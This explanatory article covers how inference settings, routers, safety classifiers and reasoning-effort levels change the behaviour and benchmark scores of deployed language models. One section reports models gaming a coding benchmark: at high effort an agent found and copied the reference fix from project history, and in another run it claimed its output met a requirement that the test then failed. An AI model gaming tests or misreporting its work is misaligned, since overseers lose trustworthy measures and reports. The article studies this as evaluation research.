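# How Inference Settings and Live Updates Change the Behaviour of Deployed AI Models

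## What produces an answer besides the model's weights?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in small pieces, estimating at each step which piece should come next. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until its output fits large bodies of text and, in later stages, the preferences of people and automatic graders. The developer then deploys the model by putting it on servers where people and other programs can send it requests. Inference means running a trained model.

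Inference doesn't change a model's weights, which stay fixed until the provider retrains or replaces the model. But the answer also depends on the instructions that accompany the question, how much reasoning the model may do, the tools it has, the filters that can stop a reply, and the server it runs on. These make up the configuration. People use the weights and configuration together, though they usually talk as if a name such as GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5.5 referred only to the weights. Either the weights or the configuration can change while the name stays the same.

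### The path of a request

Suppose someone asks a chat assistant whether ibuprofen is safe to take with blood-pressure tablets. They type the question into a product, such as ChatGPT or the Claude app. A software developer could send the same question through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program call the provider's models directly. The developer names the model and sets many of the options, whereas in a product the company has already chosen most of them. Providers arrange the later steps in different orders, and many requests skip some of them.

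The product places a system prompt ahead of the question, giving the model instructions about such things as tone, role and safety that the user usually can't see. Anthropic's apps start every conversation with one. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, it provides current information and encourages certain behaviour, such as discussing topics factually, and the company updates it periodically, but these updates do not apply to the API. For current models, Anthropic publishes only the version it uses in some chats with web search turned off. A user who lets the assistant search the web for drug interactions therefore cannot look up the exact instructions behind the answer.

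Software then splits the whole text into tokens, the units a model reads and writes. A token may be a word, part of a word or a single character. For Claude models, Anthropic's *Glossary* puts the average at about 3.5 English characters. The University of Virginia's glossary defines the context window as the largest number of tokens a model can process at once, counting both input and output. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, one of its most capable models, gives a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. A question about ibuprofen takes up a few dozen tokens, but the system prompt, tool descriptions and earlier conversation share the same window and can take up far more.

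In some products, a router now selects which model receives a request. OpenAI wrote in its *Model Release Notes* in October 2025 that a router in ChatGPT had been sending sensitive parts of conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to models that reason before they answer. Routers also change over time. In late 2026, ChatGPT's fast "Instant" setting on the Plus and Pro plans does not automatically move hard questions to a higher thinking level, though OpenAI notes that ChatGPT can still switch automatically for safety.

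A safety classifier, which sorts requests or replies by kind of risk and can block them, may also examine the exchange. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that in the API for several recent Claude models, a classifier's refusal arrives as a normal response with a marker in it, either before any text appears or partway through an answer. The ibuprofen question would probably pass, although Anthropic warns that beneficial work in the life sciences can trigger its biology category. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request may instead go to another model, as described in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Anyone who counts a model's refusals from the outside is therefore likely to include some that came from the classifier rather than the model's weights.

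Unless something stops it, a request reaches a snapshot, one fixed version of a model with its own identifier. Users and developers often use a less specific name. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall distinguish snapshot identifiers from family identifiers such as "GPT-5", which denote a product line. Aliases fall between the two, as names that the provider can point at a newer snapshot. An alias can differ from the name of the model that runs. According to OpenAI, for example, a request for gpt-5.6 goes to a model called gpt-5.6-sol. Several companies may also serve the same openly published weights, each at its own address, or endpoint, with its own hardware and limits.

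The model now generates text by sampling. At each step it assigns a raw score *z* to every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns these scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here T is the temperature, which controls randomness. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it out. The software draws a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. Because each draw affects all later ones, two runs of the same request can end up giving different advice. A temperature of zero should remove the randomness by always taking the top token, but Anthropic warns in its glossary that identical inputs may still give different outputs.

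Many current models first generate reasoning tokens, in which they work towards an answer. OpenAI says they can number from a few hundred to tens of thousands, depending on the problem. The company's API does not show these tokens, but they take up room in the context window and the customer pays for them as output. A reasoning-effort setting, with values such as low, medium and high, influences how much the model reasons.

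For the ibuprofen question, the model may also need a recent drug-interaction list. It can't fetch one by generating text alone, so it produces a tool call, a structured request for an action such as a web search. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the search and adds the result to the context, and generation resumes. When this loop ends, the product displays the reply under the name of a model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), a position paper on evaluation, lists the decisions built into a harness: what goes into the context, how to run tools and interpret their output, when to retry, what to summarise and when to stop. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also uses the word for testing software, and separates the agent harness, which lets a model act, from the evaluation harness, which runs tests and grades the results.

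### Why a score belongs to a pair

Because sampling involves chance, a model has a probability distribution over possible answers to a request, and each answer is one draw from it. If *w* is the weights and *c* is the configuration, the probability of answer *y* to request *x* is P(y | x, w, c). A test supplies a set of requests and a rule for grading the answers, such as 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The score, S(w, c), is the expected grade averaged over all the requests. A real test estimates this score from a limited number of attempts, so a second run can give a slightly different figure.

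Weights never produce an answer without some configuration. Even the simplest API call has a temperature, a length limit and a server. Published tables often present results as though they depended on the weights alone, which would allow the simpler notation S(w).

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, imagine two clinical assistants with identical weights. One passes each question straight to the model and returns its first response. The other has a harness that makes the model ask for the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. When asked about a drug interaction, the first assistant answers, while the second withholds a recommendation until it has the missing information. Testing the model alone would give the same result for both. The example shows that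 weights alone do not determine behaviour, but only measurement can show how much behaviour usually changes.

*IB²* (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026), a protocol for testing business AI systems, defines the system under test by eight components: the model's identity, the serving route, the numerical precision, the reasoning effort, the limits on context and tool use, the tools themselves, the required output format and the evaluation harness. Under the protocol, two systems that differ only in their route count as different systems, and a score for one may not be applied to the other. The list has no separate entry for what a product remembers about its user. No list of what belongs in *c* is likely to be complete, so a tester has to judge which omissions could matter for the behaviour in question.

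Suppose an older model A scored 60% at medium effort without web search, and a newer model B scored 68% at high effort with it. The eight-point gain is S(B, c₂) − S(A, c₁), so both the weights and the configuration differ between the two terms. The whole gain could come from the search tool. B could even be weaker than A under equal conditions, with the better configuration hiding the loss. A crossed result, either A under c₂ or B under c₁, would let an analyst split the eight points between model and configuration.

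Giving both models the same configuration is the obvious remedy, but it is difficult. OpenAI tunes thinking time separately for each of its models and warns in its release notes that thinking times are not directly comparable across them. A "high" setting may therefore give A and B very different amounts of thinking time. A configuration may also suit one model better than another. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of medical tasks, treats this interaction between model and harness as a separate source of variation, alongside the effect of the model, the effect of the harness and the variation between repeated runs. Where the interaction is large, B may lead A by a wide margin in one harness and not at all in another.

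Stenstrom and colleagues go further and argue that no model-only score exists for models with unpublished weights, because an outside tester never controls the route, the precision and the limits together. This seems right if a model-only score requires everything else to be known and fixed. A tester could still report a more modest result, the difference between A and B under the settings the tester can control, with the rest unknown.

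### Changes to the model, the system and the surface

Providers change what they serve over time, and it helps to know which part they changed. Abraham and Bucknall, who created a scorecard of how openly providers disclose such changes, sort them into three layers. The model layer covers the weights, the system layer covers components such as system prompts, classifiers, tools and routing, and the surface layer covers differences between the places where people can use a model.

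OpenAI's release notes include examples of changes to the model, the system and the surface. On 3 October 2025 the company updated GPT-5 Instant, having trained it to recognise signs of distress more accurately. This changed the model's weights, *w*, but not its name. On 22 January 2026 OpenAI changed the system by making GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality more conversational. It titled the entry a system prompt update, and the change needed no new weights. On 13 February 2026 the company changed the surface by removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It left the API as it was, so developers could still call the model that day.

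OpenAI announced all three. Abraham and Bucknall use the term "silent update" for an undisclosed change by a provider that materially affects behaviour. It can be very hard to establish which layer such an update changed. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, point out that a shift in a hosted model's behaviour may come from new weights, revised safety policies, the serving system or ordinary randomness, and that providers seldom release enough detail to identify the cause.

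The boundaries between layers are not entirely clear either. Quantization stores the weights as rounded numbers so that the model costs less to run. Abraham and Bucknall treat it as a change to the model layer, but Stenstrom and colleagues list numerical precision separately from the model's identity. For someone reading test results, the classification matters less than whether the tester recorded the precision.

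### At its best, by default, and in a product today

Two people can disagree about how good a model is because they have different configurations in mind. One may want to know the best the model can do, which is the highest S(w, c) over all the configurations someone might reasonably use. This matters to someone who worries about dangerous abilities, or who has a hard problem and money to spend. No tester can try every configuration, so the best score found may be below the true maximum. It may also be too high, because picking the highest of many noisy scores favours those raised by chance. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for comparing AI with human cognition, favours testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, but concedes that unrestricted tools could make it unclear what a score means.

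A model's default behaviour is what it does when the user leaves every option alone. A description of that behaviour must also specify whose defaults apply. OpenAI's API runs GPT-5.5 at medium effort unless the developer asks for something else, and the company says that defaults vary by model. An app adds its own system prompt and perhaps its own tools, so its default configuration differs from the API's.

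Someone deciding whether to rely on an assistant needs to know how that product behaves now, which depends on the date and the account. In December 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, free ChatGPT users get GPT-5.6 Luna, while paying users who pick GPT-6 get GPT-6 Sol at most thinking levels. When subscribers to the $200 Pro plan use up their weekly allowance for GPT-6 Pro, ChatGPT automatically switches them to GPT-5.6 at medium thinking. Two people who ask ChatGPT about ibuprofen on the same afternoon may well be using different weights.

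A benchmark score at maximum effort is weak evidence of how a model will perform under other conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* stresses that a system intended for a specific setting also needs to be tested on the work it will do there. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), which takes automated driving as its main example, argues more generally that evaluators should establish which claim a measurement supports, and under which conditions, before asking how high the score is. A developer may report a record result at the highest effort, a researcher may find an ordinary one with the default settings, and a free user may get a poor answer from the app. All three reports can be accurate because each concerns a different pair of *w* and *c*.

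## What does a reasoning-effort setting control?

In most APIs, a reasoning-effort setting is a single word in the request, such as "medium", and it rarely fixes the number of reasoning tokens. The word may set a token limit or trigger behaviour that the developer trained into the weights, and software between the user and the model may have replaced it with another word. The label is therefore a poor record of how much the model reasoned.

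### How each control reaches the model

Some reasoning models take a token budget, which developers using Gemini 2.5 Pro can set anywhere from 128 to 32,768 tokens. Google Cloud describes the budget as an upper limit, but Google's developer guide warns that the model may overshoot or undershoot it. People who run a model themselves can enforce a limit. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) did this in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* with Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They let the model reason up to the limit, inserted a message about limited time, closed the reasoning and had it answer.

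A cap on total output is blunter because it covers both the reasoning and the visible answer, and stops generation when reached. OpenAI warns that this can happen before any visible text appears, so the customer pays for reasoning and gets no answer. It suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens to start with. If a tester raises the effort level but keeps a small cap, scores could fall because answers are missing.

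An effort level does not use such a counter. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models, whose weights are public, to support low, medium and high reasoning. The level reaches the model as text in the system message, such as "Reasoning: high", and training has linked those words to longer or shorter reasoning. Claude's setting works similarly. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that the effort value becomes part of the prompt. Changing the level between requests can therefore force the server to process earlier parts of a conversation again.

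Users can also ask for more or less reasoning in their messages. Anthropic suggests adding "Please think hard before responding" to encourage it, or "Answer directly without deliberating" to suppress it. It recommends adjusting the effort level first, because the effect of such a request can depend on its exact wording.

Many current models also reason adaptively, which means they vary the amount of reasoning with the question and may skip it entirely. Claude skips reasoning on simple tasks at low effort and may skip it on simple queries at medium. It almost always reasons at high effort, and always does at the two levels above that. Gemini models adjust their reasoning to the complexity of the request by default, and OpenAI says its models use fewer tokens on simple tasks at every effort level. The same effort setting can therefore produce very different amounts of reasoning on two questions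 in the same test.

Anthropic and Google have both deprecated token budgets in favour of effort levels, according to *Reasoning*, a page in the documentation for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models. Anthropic removed the budget from Claude 4.7 and later models. Google still accepts one for Gemini 3 models but warns that it may give unexpected performance with Gemini 3 Pro, and a request that contains both a budget and a level returns an error. The change makes an outside tester's job harder because a level such as "medium" has no unit, whereas a budget of 10,000 tokens, though an imperfect control, meant something outside the model it applied to.

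### Equal labels, unequal treatments

Inspect accepts seven effort values, from "none" to "max", and translates each into a form the provider's API accepts. UK AISI publishes these translations along with each model's default. The table gives some of them as of late November 2026. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi, documents the Kimi K3 settings itself.

| Model | Default effort | Can a user turn reasoning off? | What happens to some labels |
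|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | high | Yes, at high effort or below | Inspect sends "minimal" as low |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | medium | No | With "none", the model still reasons at its default |
| GPT-6 Astra | medium | No | The API rejects "none" and "minimal" |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | high | No | Inspect sends "xhigh" and "max" as high |
| Grok 4.5 | high | No | xAI treats "xhigh" as high |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | high | Yes | DeepSeek runs "low" as high |
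| Kimi K3 | max | No | The API supports only low, high and max |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | off | Yes | Inspect sends every level from "minimal" to "max" as high |

By default, Kimi K3 runs at its highest reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra at a middle level, and Mistral Medium 3.5 without reasoning. Setting all three to the same named level would not make their effort equal either.

An error message, such as GPT-6 Astra's, alerts the user, but a substitution is more troublesome because the request succeeds. DeepSeek V4 Pro runs low-effort requests at high effort, so a researcher who compared the two settings could find the same accuracy and wrongly conclude that effort makes no difference. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* discloses this mapping, which the company has indicated will change, but a reader of the published result would have no reason to look it up. The documentation can also be inconsistent.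 The English page says V4 Pro runs "xhigh" as max, while the Chinese version, DeepSeek's *思考模式*, gives a single mapping in which "xhigh" becomes high.

Intermediaries add translations of their own. Vercel runs a gateway that passes requests on to many providers' models. As Vercel's *AI Gateway Google and Vertex Reasoning* explains, its shared effort setting keeps "low" as low on Gemini 3-family models and turns the other levels into high. A comparison of medium with high through that setting would compare high with itself, even though many of these models have a real medium level. OpenRouter, another gateway, converts labels into budgets for models that need them:

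budget = clamp(max_tokens × ratio, 1024, 128000)

Here max_tokens is the cap on total output, and "clamp" keeps the result between the two limits. The ratio is 0.2 for low, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for high. With a cap of 64,000 tokens, "high" means a budget of 51,200. With a cap of 10,000, it means 8,000, which is less than the 32,000 that "medium" gives under the larger cap. When Inspect sends requests directly to older Claude models, it sets the "high" budget to 16,000 tokens regardless of the cap.

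The same effort label can also mean different things in different versions of a model. Anthropic's *Effort* describes Claude Sonnet 5 at medium as comparable to Sonnet 4.6 at high, and notes that Sonnet 5.5's levels don't produce the same amount of thinking as Sonnet 5's. The default level also dropped from high in Opus 5 to medium in Opus 5.5, so someone who upgraded without specifying an effort and noticed a difference would have changed both the weights and the effort level.

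Even the default levels are hard to establish from documentation, because sources disagree. For GPT-5.1, UK AISI lists the default as medium, but Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type* lists it as none, meaning no reasoning at all. UK AISI lists medium for the preview version of Gemini 3 Flash, while Google lists high for Gemini 3 Flash. For Opus 4.6 and 4.7, UK AISI lists "adaptive" and Anthropic lists high. Some of these entries may be out of date or may describe different services. A tester can avoid most of the problem by setting the level explicitly and recording what the software sent.

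Effort can restrict other settings too. GPT-5.5 and later OpenAI models reject a temperature value when they reason at the default effort, and GPT-6 Astra rejects one at any effort. Inspect then drops the temperature and issues a warning, so a tester who set it to zero to reduce randomness doesn't get that setting. OpenAI's recent models also have a "pro" mode, which does more work on each request. It is independent of effort, so "high" effort in pro mode is a different configuration from "high" in standard mode.

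### The wider reach of Claude's setting

OpenAI and Google describe their settings as controls on reasoning. Anthropic says its effort setting affects all the tokens in a response, including explanations and tool calls, and works even with thinking turned off. At lower levels, Claude tends to make fewer tool calls, combine several operations into one, and act without first explaining its plan. At higher levels, it may make more tool calls, describe its plan, and summarise its changes in detail.

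In Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, effort also affects how far the model takes a task before returning to the user. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* associates higher effort with reading more files, running more tests and double-checking. At lower effort, the model is more likely to ask the user for missing context than to use tokens finding it. For the question about ibuprofen and blood-pressure tablets, Claude might consult several sources at high effort but run only one search at low effort. The low-effort answer could be worse because the model had seen less evidence, even if it reasoned about that evidence equally well.

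Mühlbacher (2026), in *Caution*, reports that FutureSearch, a company that builds AI research tools, came across this by accident while testing Claude Opus 4.6 on its web-research benchmark. At low effort, the model seemed to ignore instructions in the system prompt about when and how to search the web. Medium was the lowest level at which it followed them. Mühlbacher inferred this from transcripts and gives no failure rates, so the report is an anecdote about one model and one set of instructions. It is consistent with Anthropic's warning that, with long agent prompts, Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search, stop early or leave out a check at low effort. A tester who knew the model's name but not the effort setting could easily have attributed FutureSearch's result to the model's weights.

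The setting's effects vary even among Claude models. Effort formally applies to all output, but Anthropic notes that changing it does not reliably shorten Opus 5's visible replies and barely changes the length of Fable 5.2's. Opus 4.7 follows the lower levels more strictly than Opus 4.6 did. OpenAI and Google describe their settings more narrowly, but the effects may still be broader than described, since a model that reasons for longer may also use more tools.

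### Ceiling or dial

A reasoning-effort setting could scale how much a model reasons about everything, as people tend to assume, or it could cap the amount of reasoning. If L* is the number of reasoning tokens a model would generate with no restriction, scaling gives a length of k × L*, with a larger *k* at higher effort, while a cap of *b* tokens gives min(L*, b). Increasing *k* lengthens the reasoning on every question that gets any, but raising the cap makes no difference to easy questions that were already below it.

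On easy prompts, GPT-5.6's reasoning-effort setting acts more like an upper limit on reasoning. UK AISI notes that the model may use no reasoning tokens on these prompts, even at higher effort levels.

Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, found something similar in the two gpt-oss models. They mainly studied whether the length of a model's reasoning tracks the time people take on the same problems. They gave the models 448 problems in arithmetic, logic, relational reasoning and everyday causal judgement, at low, medium and high effort, with temperature set to zero. To check that the setting had an effect, they divided the average number of reasoning tokens at high effort by the average at low effort. For arithmetic the ratio was about 1.0, meaning almost no difference. The differences were larger on tasks that needed longer reasoning, but still small compared with the differences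 between tasks. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting limits how many tokens a model can generate, and that the model's training largely determines how many it uses on each problem.

Most of these problems, however, were short and needed little reasoning, which makes it hard to tell a setting that caps reasoning length from one that adjusts it only weakly. The levels differ clearly on harder material. OpenAI's model card shows average length rising with each level on competition mathematics and graduate science questions, with gpt-oss-20b averaging over 20,000 reasoning tokens per problem on the mathematics.

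The setting evidently also changes how gpt-oss models reason from the beginning, as well as how long they continue. Carlon and colleagues trained a simple text classifier to guess the effort level from the first 64 tokens of gpt-oss's reasoning. It was right about 70% of the time, compared with about a third for random guessing among three levels. A strict ceiling would leave the start of the reasoning unchanged, because the model would not yet be near the limit. "Ceiling" fairly describes what happens on easy questions, but the level is not a hard limit. Anthropic makes a compatible point about Claude, which still thinks about difficult problems at lower effort, but less than at higher effort.

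Anyone comparing effort levels needs to know whether the model reasoned more at the higher setting. The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google APIs all return a count of reasoning tokens. If the counts at low and high effort are nearly equal, equal accuracy is no evidence that reasoning is unhelpful. The counts are less useful for comparing model families, because each family may divide text into tokens differently.

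### Better early answers, or just earlier ones?

A model that gives a good answer after 500 tokens at low effort might have reasoned more efficiently than at high effort, or it might have reasoned the same way and stopped sooner. The usual chart of accuracy against total length can't distinguish these explanations. Carlon and colleagues did so by comparing two runs of the same question at the same point. If one run was still reasoning at that point, they cut it off and read the model's preferred answer from the probabilities it gave to the answer letters. They used 198 graduate science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark and 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects.

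The first test on gpt-oss compared completed reasoning at low or medium effort with high-effort reasoning cut to the same length. The lower setting was ahead by 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points in all eight comparisons. But the lower-effort reasoning had ended on its own, while the high-effort reasoning was usually interrupted partway.

The researchers therefore also stopped both runs at 512 tokens and divided the pairs by which runs had finished. The total gap in accuracy is

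gap = Σₛ πₛ Δₛ

where πₛ is the share of pairs in state *s* and Δₛ is the accuracy difference within that state. The four states are both finished, neither finished, and only one or only the other finished. Pairs in which only the lower-effort run had finished added between 3.4 and 15.8 points to its lead. Pairs in which both were still reasoning contributed between −1.0 and 3.2 points, and none of the accuracy differences within that group was clearly distinguishable from zero. Most of the early advantage came from stopping sooner. High effort could still be more accurate when the researchers let it finish.

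Instructions in the prompt produced a different pattern in Qwen3-14B. A prompt that asked for concise reasoning and announced a token limit shortened the reasoning by 12–17% but gave no consistent improvement at matched points. The size of the limit hardly mattered. As it rose from 512 to 16,384 tokens, the median length on the science questions rose only from about 3,740 to 3,925 tokens. A classifier could usually identify the exact limit from the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt, but that signal mostly disappeared once reasoning began.

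Another instruction to Qwen was to reason concisely and prioritise an early usable answer, with no stated limit. On MMLU-Pro, it raised accuracy at 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5%. Some of this gain came from runs finishing earlier, but accuracy also rose 2.7 points among pairs in which neither run had finished, so the instruction also improved the unfinished reasoning. By 2,048 tokens, the overall gain had fallen to one point, too small to distinguish from chance.

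Carlon and colleagues tested prompts and trained effort levels on different model families, so their results don't show that prompts work better. Their main tests also used multiple-choice questions, and forcing an answer from unfinished reasoning may not reproduce what a deployed model would do. Within gpt-oss, though, the finding can help users choose an effort level. Someone with a tight deadline may do better with low effort because the model can finish its answer in time, and someone who can wait has reason to try high effort.

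Lower-effort runs picked the correct option more often than high-effort reasoning cut off at the same length, but when they were wrong, they had often given the correct option almost no probability. When they stopped, they put its probability below 0.0001 in 21–36% of cases, compared with 0.2–12% for the cut-off high-effort reasoning.

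## What changes when a model is given more reasoning effort?

Users who raise a model's effort setting usually pay more and wait longer in the hope of a better answer. They rarely learn whether the extra effort was necessary, because they see only the run they paid for. Economists call such a purchase a credence good. Car repair is another example, since the owner may never know whether the old part would have lasted. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compares how models perform on the same tasks at each effort level.

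The researchers tested eight models: the Sol, Terra and Luna versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and four models with openly published weights (GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash). Two of the four benchmarks, the 30 problems of the AIME 2026 mathematics competition and the GPQA Diamond science questions, ask for a single answer to each question. In the other two, the model works as an agent that runs commands over many turns. Terminal-Bench has 89 command-line tasks. SWE-Bench Pro asks for repairs to real software projects, and the researchers used 44 of its tasks. For each model and benchmark, they kept the tasks, prompts and harness the same and changed only the effort level, so any difference between levels comes from the setting or from chance.

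### Average scores and individual tasks

More effort usually raised the average score. On the mathematics problems, GPT-5.6 Luna was right in 25.3% of attempts with reasoning off, 75.7% at low effort and 96.7% at xhigh, the highest level the researchers tried on the GPT-5.6 models. On Terminal-Bench, its score rose from 49.4% at low effort to 70.8% at xhigh. A model that already does well has less room to improve, as with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 96.7% on the mathematics problems at low effort and 99.7% at xhigh.

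More reasoning effort did not always raise scores. On Terminal-Bench, Inkling did best with reasoning off, scoring 42.7%, compared with 37.1% at max effort. Kimi K3 fell from 80.9% at high to 73.0% at max. But the benchmark has 89 tasks, so each of these figures has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way.

Models often failed some tasks at higher effort that they had solved at lower effort, even when their average score rose. Inkling had a net gain of 16 science questions between low and medium, but at medium it failed all four attempts on five questions it had solved at low. Between high and xhigh, GPT-5.6 Sol newly solved five Terminal-Bench tasks and lost eight, so its total fell from 76 to 73 of the 89. On Terminal-Bench, all eight models failed at their highest effort level on at least one task they had solved at their lowest.

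Chance, rather than extra reasoning, may explain the failures on those tasks, because the researchers ran each agentic task only once per level. If a model has probability *p* of solving a task at both levels, the probability that it succeeds at the lower level and fails at the higher is p(1 − p). If Sol had a 90% chance of solving each of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks at both levels, we would expect it to solve about eight (89 × 0.9 × 0.1) at the lower level and fail them at the higher, even though effort made no difference.

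Sun and colleagues checked this with published results from DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks with four runs per task at each effort level. They counted a task as lost only if all four runs at the higher level failed. Each of the five models they could check lost at least one task at every step up. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, gained 7 tasks and lost 12 between high and xhigh. But chance would produce about as many losses, so they call them observed reversals and do not claim that higher effort made any particular task harder. The distinction may matter little to someone who gets a single run, since raising the effort doesn't guarantee that a previously solved task will be solved again.

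### The cost of tasks that every level solves

To separate wasted from useful spending, the researchers looked only at tasks that a model solved at every effort level. Higher effort was unnecessary for these tasks but nearly always cost more. On Terminal-Bench, going from low to xhigh effort raised the average cost 2.5-fold for GPT-5.6 Sol and threefold for Claude Sonnet 5. On SWE-Bench Pro, Sol's cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24 per task. In the most extreme case, a model's highest effort level cost 42 times as much as its lowest.

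Reasoning tokens account for only part of this. An agent's harness sends the accumulated history back to the model at every call, and the customer pays for that input each time. If each call adds about *a* tokens to the history, then *n* calls send roughly

a(1 + 2 + … + n) ≈ a n² / 2

tokens in total, so twice as many calls means about four times as much input. Sol's average on the SWE-Bench Pro tasks rose from 14.7 calls at low effort to 28.4 at xhigh, and its input charges rose from $0.17 to $0.60, close to what the formula predicts. OpenAI describes its setting as a control on reasoning, but here it also nearly doubled the number of calls.

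The same arithmetic explains why turning reasoning off can be expensive. On tasks it solved at every effort level, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort, and it cost 4.58 times as much with reasoning off. It used no reasoning tokens, but its input cost rose from about a fifth of a cent to 2.6 cents per task. A model that doesn't plan may need more attempts at each step, although the study did not establish this as the cause.

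Sun and colleagues conclude that effort behaves more like a fixed multiplier on computation than an upper limit that a model can stay well below on easy tasks. This seems to contradict Hu and Wang's description of effort as a ceiling, but their easy problems were short questions. A software repair that an agent can complete at every effort level may still take dozens of steps, and the model can reason more at each one. Raising even a strict ceiling would make such tasks cost more if the lower ceiling had been cutting the reasoning short. The ceiling view is still a poor guide to what an agent will cost, because a cap on reasoning does not by itself account for the additional calls.

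### Finding an answer instead of working it out

Agents also worked differently at higher effort. The original SWE-Bench Pro environment includes each project's version history, which can contain the reference fix (the change the project's own programmers made to solve the problem). An agent that finds this fix can copy it. GPT-5.6 Sol read the reference fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh.

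In one task, Sol with reasoning off repaired the code from the problem description in 15 calls for $0.19. At xhigh it did the same work, then searched the history, found the fix, overwrote its own file with it and confirmed that the two matched exactly. This run took 27 calls and cost $1.00. The benchmark counted both runs as successes.

Sun and colleagues then built a corrected version by removing the history and restricting network access to approved sites that distribute software packages. Sol's solve rate fell from 77.3% to 59.1% at xhigh effort, but only from 61.4% to 59.1% at low, so xhigh's 16-point advantage disappeared. Sol still tried to look up answers online on 9.1% of tasks at low and 68.2% at xhigh, but the restrictions blocked these attempts.

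All eight models scored lower in the corrected environment at their highest effort, by between 11.4 and 29.5 points, and for five of them the drop was too large to attribute to chance. Some models still improved with more effort in that environment. DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from 54.5% at low to 72.7% at max, while Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 56.8% at low to 50.0% at xhigh, but 44 tasks are too few to establish which models gain. The benchmark also puts high effort at a disadvantage by counting any run costing more than $5 as a failure. The network restriction may have blocked honest uses of the web, such as reading documentation, but the original scores still made a good deal of copying look like better problem-solving.

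Agents also checked their work more at higher effort. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 label the steps in a sample of runs and counted those that planned, ran or confirmed a check. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest effort levels, the average number of these steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3. On tasks that it failed at both levels, the average rose from 4.3 to 5.5, so the extra checking did not lead to a pass. Agents sometimes checked incorrectly. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort reported that its output met a numerical requirement, but the output failed the benchmark's own test of that requirement, while the low-effort run passed.

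### Starting low and escalating after a failure

If low effort is often enough, a user could start there and pay for more only when the first attempt fails. Sun and colleagues call this naive laddering. The model makes one attempt at its lowest reasoning level, and an outside check tests the result. If it fails, the model starts over at its highest level, and the user pays for both attempts.

Laddering cut the median cost by 25.3% on the mathematics problems, 41.5% on the science questions and 15.5% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro, compared with always using the highest effort level. On Terminal-Bench, it raised every model's success rate but made four of the eight models more expensive. Kimi K3's success rate rose from 73.0% to 84.3% at 30.5% lower cost, while DeepSeek V4 Flash cost 88.3% more.

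The laddering rule matched or beat top effort for every model on every benchmark, but this is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers reconstructed the results from existing runs and counted a task as solved if either the low or the high run had solved it, so the total could not be lower than at high effort alone. They made a fairer comparison with the DeepSWE runs by also allowing two attempts at a fixed effort level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 59.6% of tasks with up to two attempts at low effort, 76.8% with laddering and 79.9% with up to two attempts at xhigh. Laddering's success rate was about three percentage points lower than that of two attempts at xhigh, but it cost over a third less, at $3.80 per task instead of $6.04. Low effort rarely worked for GPT-5.6 Luna, which solved 2.8% of tasks with two attempts at low effort, 57.1% with laddering and 70.6% with two attempts at xhigh.

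Laddering depends on a reliable way to check whether the answer is right. Software often has tests that can do this, but someone who asks an assistant whether ibuprofen is safe with blood-pressure tablets has no similar check. The user is left with a wrong answer if the check passes it, and pays for an unnecessary second run if the check rejects a right one. Sun and colleagues also had each model choose its own effort level from the task description, which would need no check, but this was not consistently better than assigning levels at random.

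### Web research and inverse scaling

Raising reasoning effort had more mixed effects on web research than on mathematics. *More reasoning tokens helps Claude, but not GPT or Gemini* (Mühlbacher, 2026) reports FutureSearch's tests on more than 150 tasks, such as finding datasets and verifying facts. From low to high effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 50.4% to 54.9% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 53.1% to 55.0%, while the older Opus 4.5 stayed at about 55%. GPT-5's score fell from 49.6% to 48.1%. Gemini 3 Flash's fell from 49.9% to 47.9%, and its cost per task nearly tripled to $0.14.

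In *Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy* (2026), an earlier post on the same tests, Mühlbacher suggests that finding information limits performance on these tasks more than reasoning does. On this account, a model at higher effort doubts good findings and pursues marginal sources. The explanation is plausible, but FutureSearch did not test it separately. The declines are also small. The post describes GPT-5's as three points, but its table shows 1.5, or two to three tasks out of 150. Neither post gives margins of error. Only Sonnet 4.6's change, a gain of 4.5 points, is much larger. Some of Opus 4.6's gain may come from instruction-following, since FutureSearch had noticed that the model seemed to ignore its search instructions at low effort. These models are now several versions old.

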